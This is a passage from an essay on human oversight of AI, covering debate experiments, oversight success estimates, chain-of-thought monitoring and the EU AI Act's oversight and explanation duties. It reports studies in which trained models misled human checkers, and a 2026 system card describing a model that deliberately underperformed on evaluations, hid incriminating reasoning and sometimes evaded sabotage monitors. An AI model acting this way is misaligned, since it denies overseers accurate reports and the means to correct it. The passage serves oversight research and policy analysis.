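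In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Those who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than those who heard one adviser. The gain was larger for people with mainstream beliefs about the disease than for sceptics, who started from less accurate beliefs.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between overseer and system. They measured ability in Elo points, a rating scale from chess on which a player who is 400 points stronger should score about ten times as much as the opponent. They fitted curves to the results of games between language models and used them to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when the system is 400 points stronger than the overseer. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for finding a security hole deliberately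 hidden in code. These figures are extrapolations from the models of the time, but the large difference between tasks suggests that no single figure can describe how well weaker overseers do.

Training a model on human approval can also make it better at getting people to accept wrong answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models this way and then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. On questions about long texts, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points after the training, although the models had become no better at the task. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. Training reinforced whatever produced answers that looked right, because those answers earned approval.

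Debate has so far worked best when the judge could check the evidence, such as a quotation from a story. A debater might have no such evidence for a causal relation that no person grasps. The two systems could still agree on an experiment that would show which of them was right, and a judge could read the result without following the theory. But the experiment would have to be safe to run. Christiano and colleagues doubt that debate solves the diamond problem even if it otherwise works, because the predictor may have learned things that the debaters cannot put into human terms with reasonable effort.

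People can check some explanations without understanding them. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, so a mathematician can rely on the conclusion even if the proof is too long for her to read. Proofs help much less with a drug or a power station, because a proof can show what follows from a model of the patient or plant but not that the model is right. The test by Xie and colleagues described earlier, which scores an explanation by the predictions it leads to, comes closer to what an overseer would need. She could apply it to an explanation she found baffling, provided she could find out whether the predictions came true.

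### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers can read these steps as well as the answer, and companies use other AI systems to search them for signs of misconduct. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, called this written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

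OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that monitoring has become harder. Astra has more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. It could also sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, OpenAI's detailed report on its tests of the model, as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

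OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote, Astra could have received fewer because it wrote less about its misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

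Changes in design could further reduce the value of written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers more than once. Such a network can do more of its work as numbers, without writing anything down. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

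A model's written reasoning is not a full substitute for understanding a causal relation. It may reveal that the model intends to cheat, which is very useful, but a model with no bad intentions can write a clear and sincere argument for a dose that turns out to be wrong. A model can also recommend the right dose because of a pattern in its activations that its written argument leaves out. Monitoring mainly addresses the gap in the trial calculation, which is that a system may behave differently when it is being tested. As monitoring gets weaker, a clean record in trials becomes less reassuring.

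### What European law asks people to understand

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these ideas into law. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring and AI built into certain regulated products. Article 14 of the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

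Overseers must also be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to detect anomalies. The Commission's original proposal, quoted in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), would have required them to "fully understand" those capacities and limitations. Lawmakers were wise to drop that wording, because nobody, including the people who trained it, fully understands the capacities of a large neural network.

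Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough that an organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could reduce its accuracy. They must also cover any features of the system that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a system with no such features does not seem to break this rule.

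Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation makes using one of the listed high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation must tell her what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the Commission's first proposal did not include this right. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, campaigned for it and says that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

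Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by Annex I. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed.

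Read literally, none of the three articles requires anyone to understand the causal relation a system relies on. Article 14 requires people to understand the system's capacities and limitations. A doctor could know that a dosing program had done well in trials on adults with healthy kidneys, and that nobody had tested it on children, without knowing why its doses work. On this reading, a well-tested program could be lawful even if nobody can explain its success, as metformin was. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats the lack of clear standards for "effective" oversight as an open problem, so courts and regulators may still interpret the articles as requiring more.

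The right to an explanation requires somewhat more, but the explanation concerns the decision rather than the world. Suppose a bank's program turns down a loan. The bank can change one entry in the application and run the program again, and may find that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €200 more a month. This counterfactual about the program helps the applicant challenge the decision if the bank recorded her income wrongly, but it does not show that a higher income would make her any more likely to repay.

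Knowing a system's limits can require causal knowledge. Suppose a developer has to list the foreseeable circumstances in which a dosing program will become less accurate. She can find some of them in test results. She can foresee others, such as a kidney disorder that no trial patient had, only if she knows something about how the drug works or how it leaves the body. The better people understand the causes involved, the more of a system's limits they can identify before patients are harmed.
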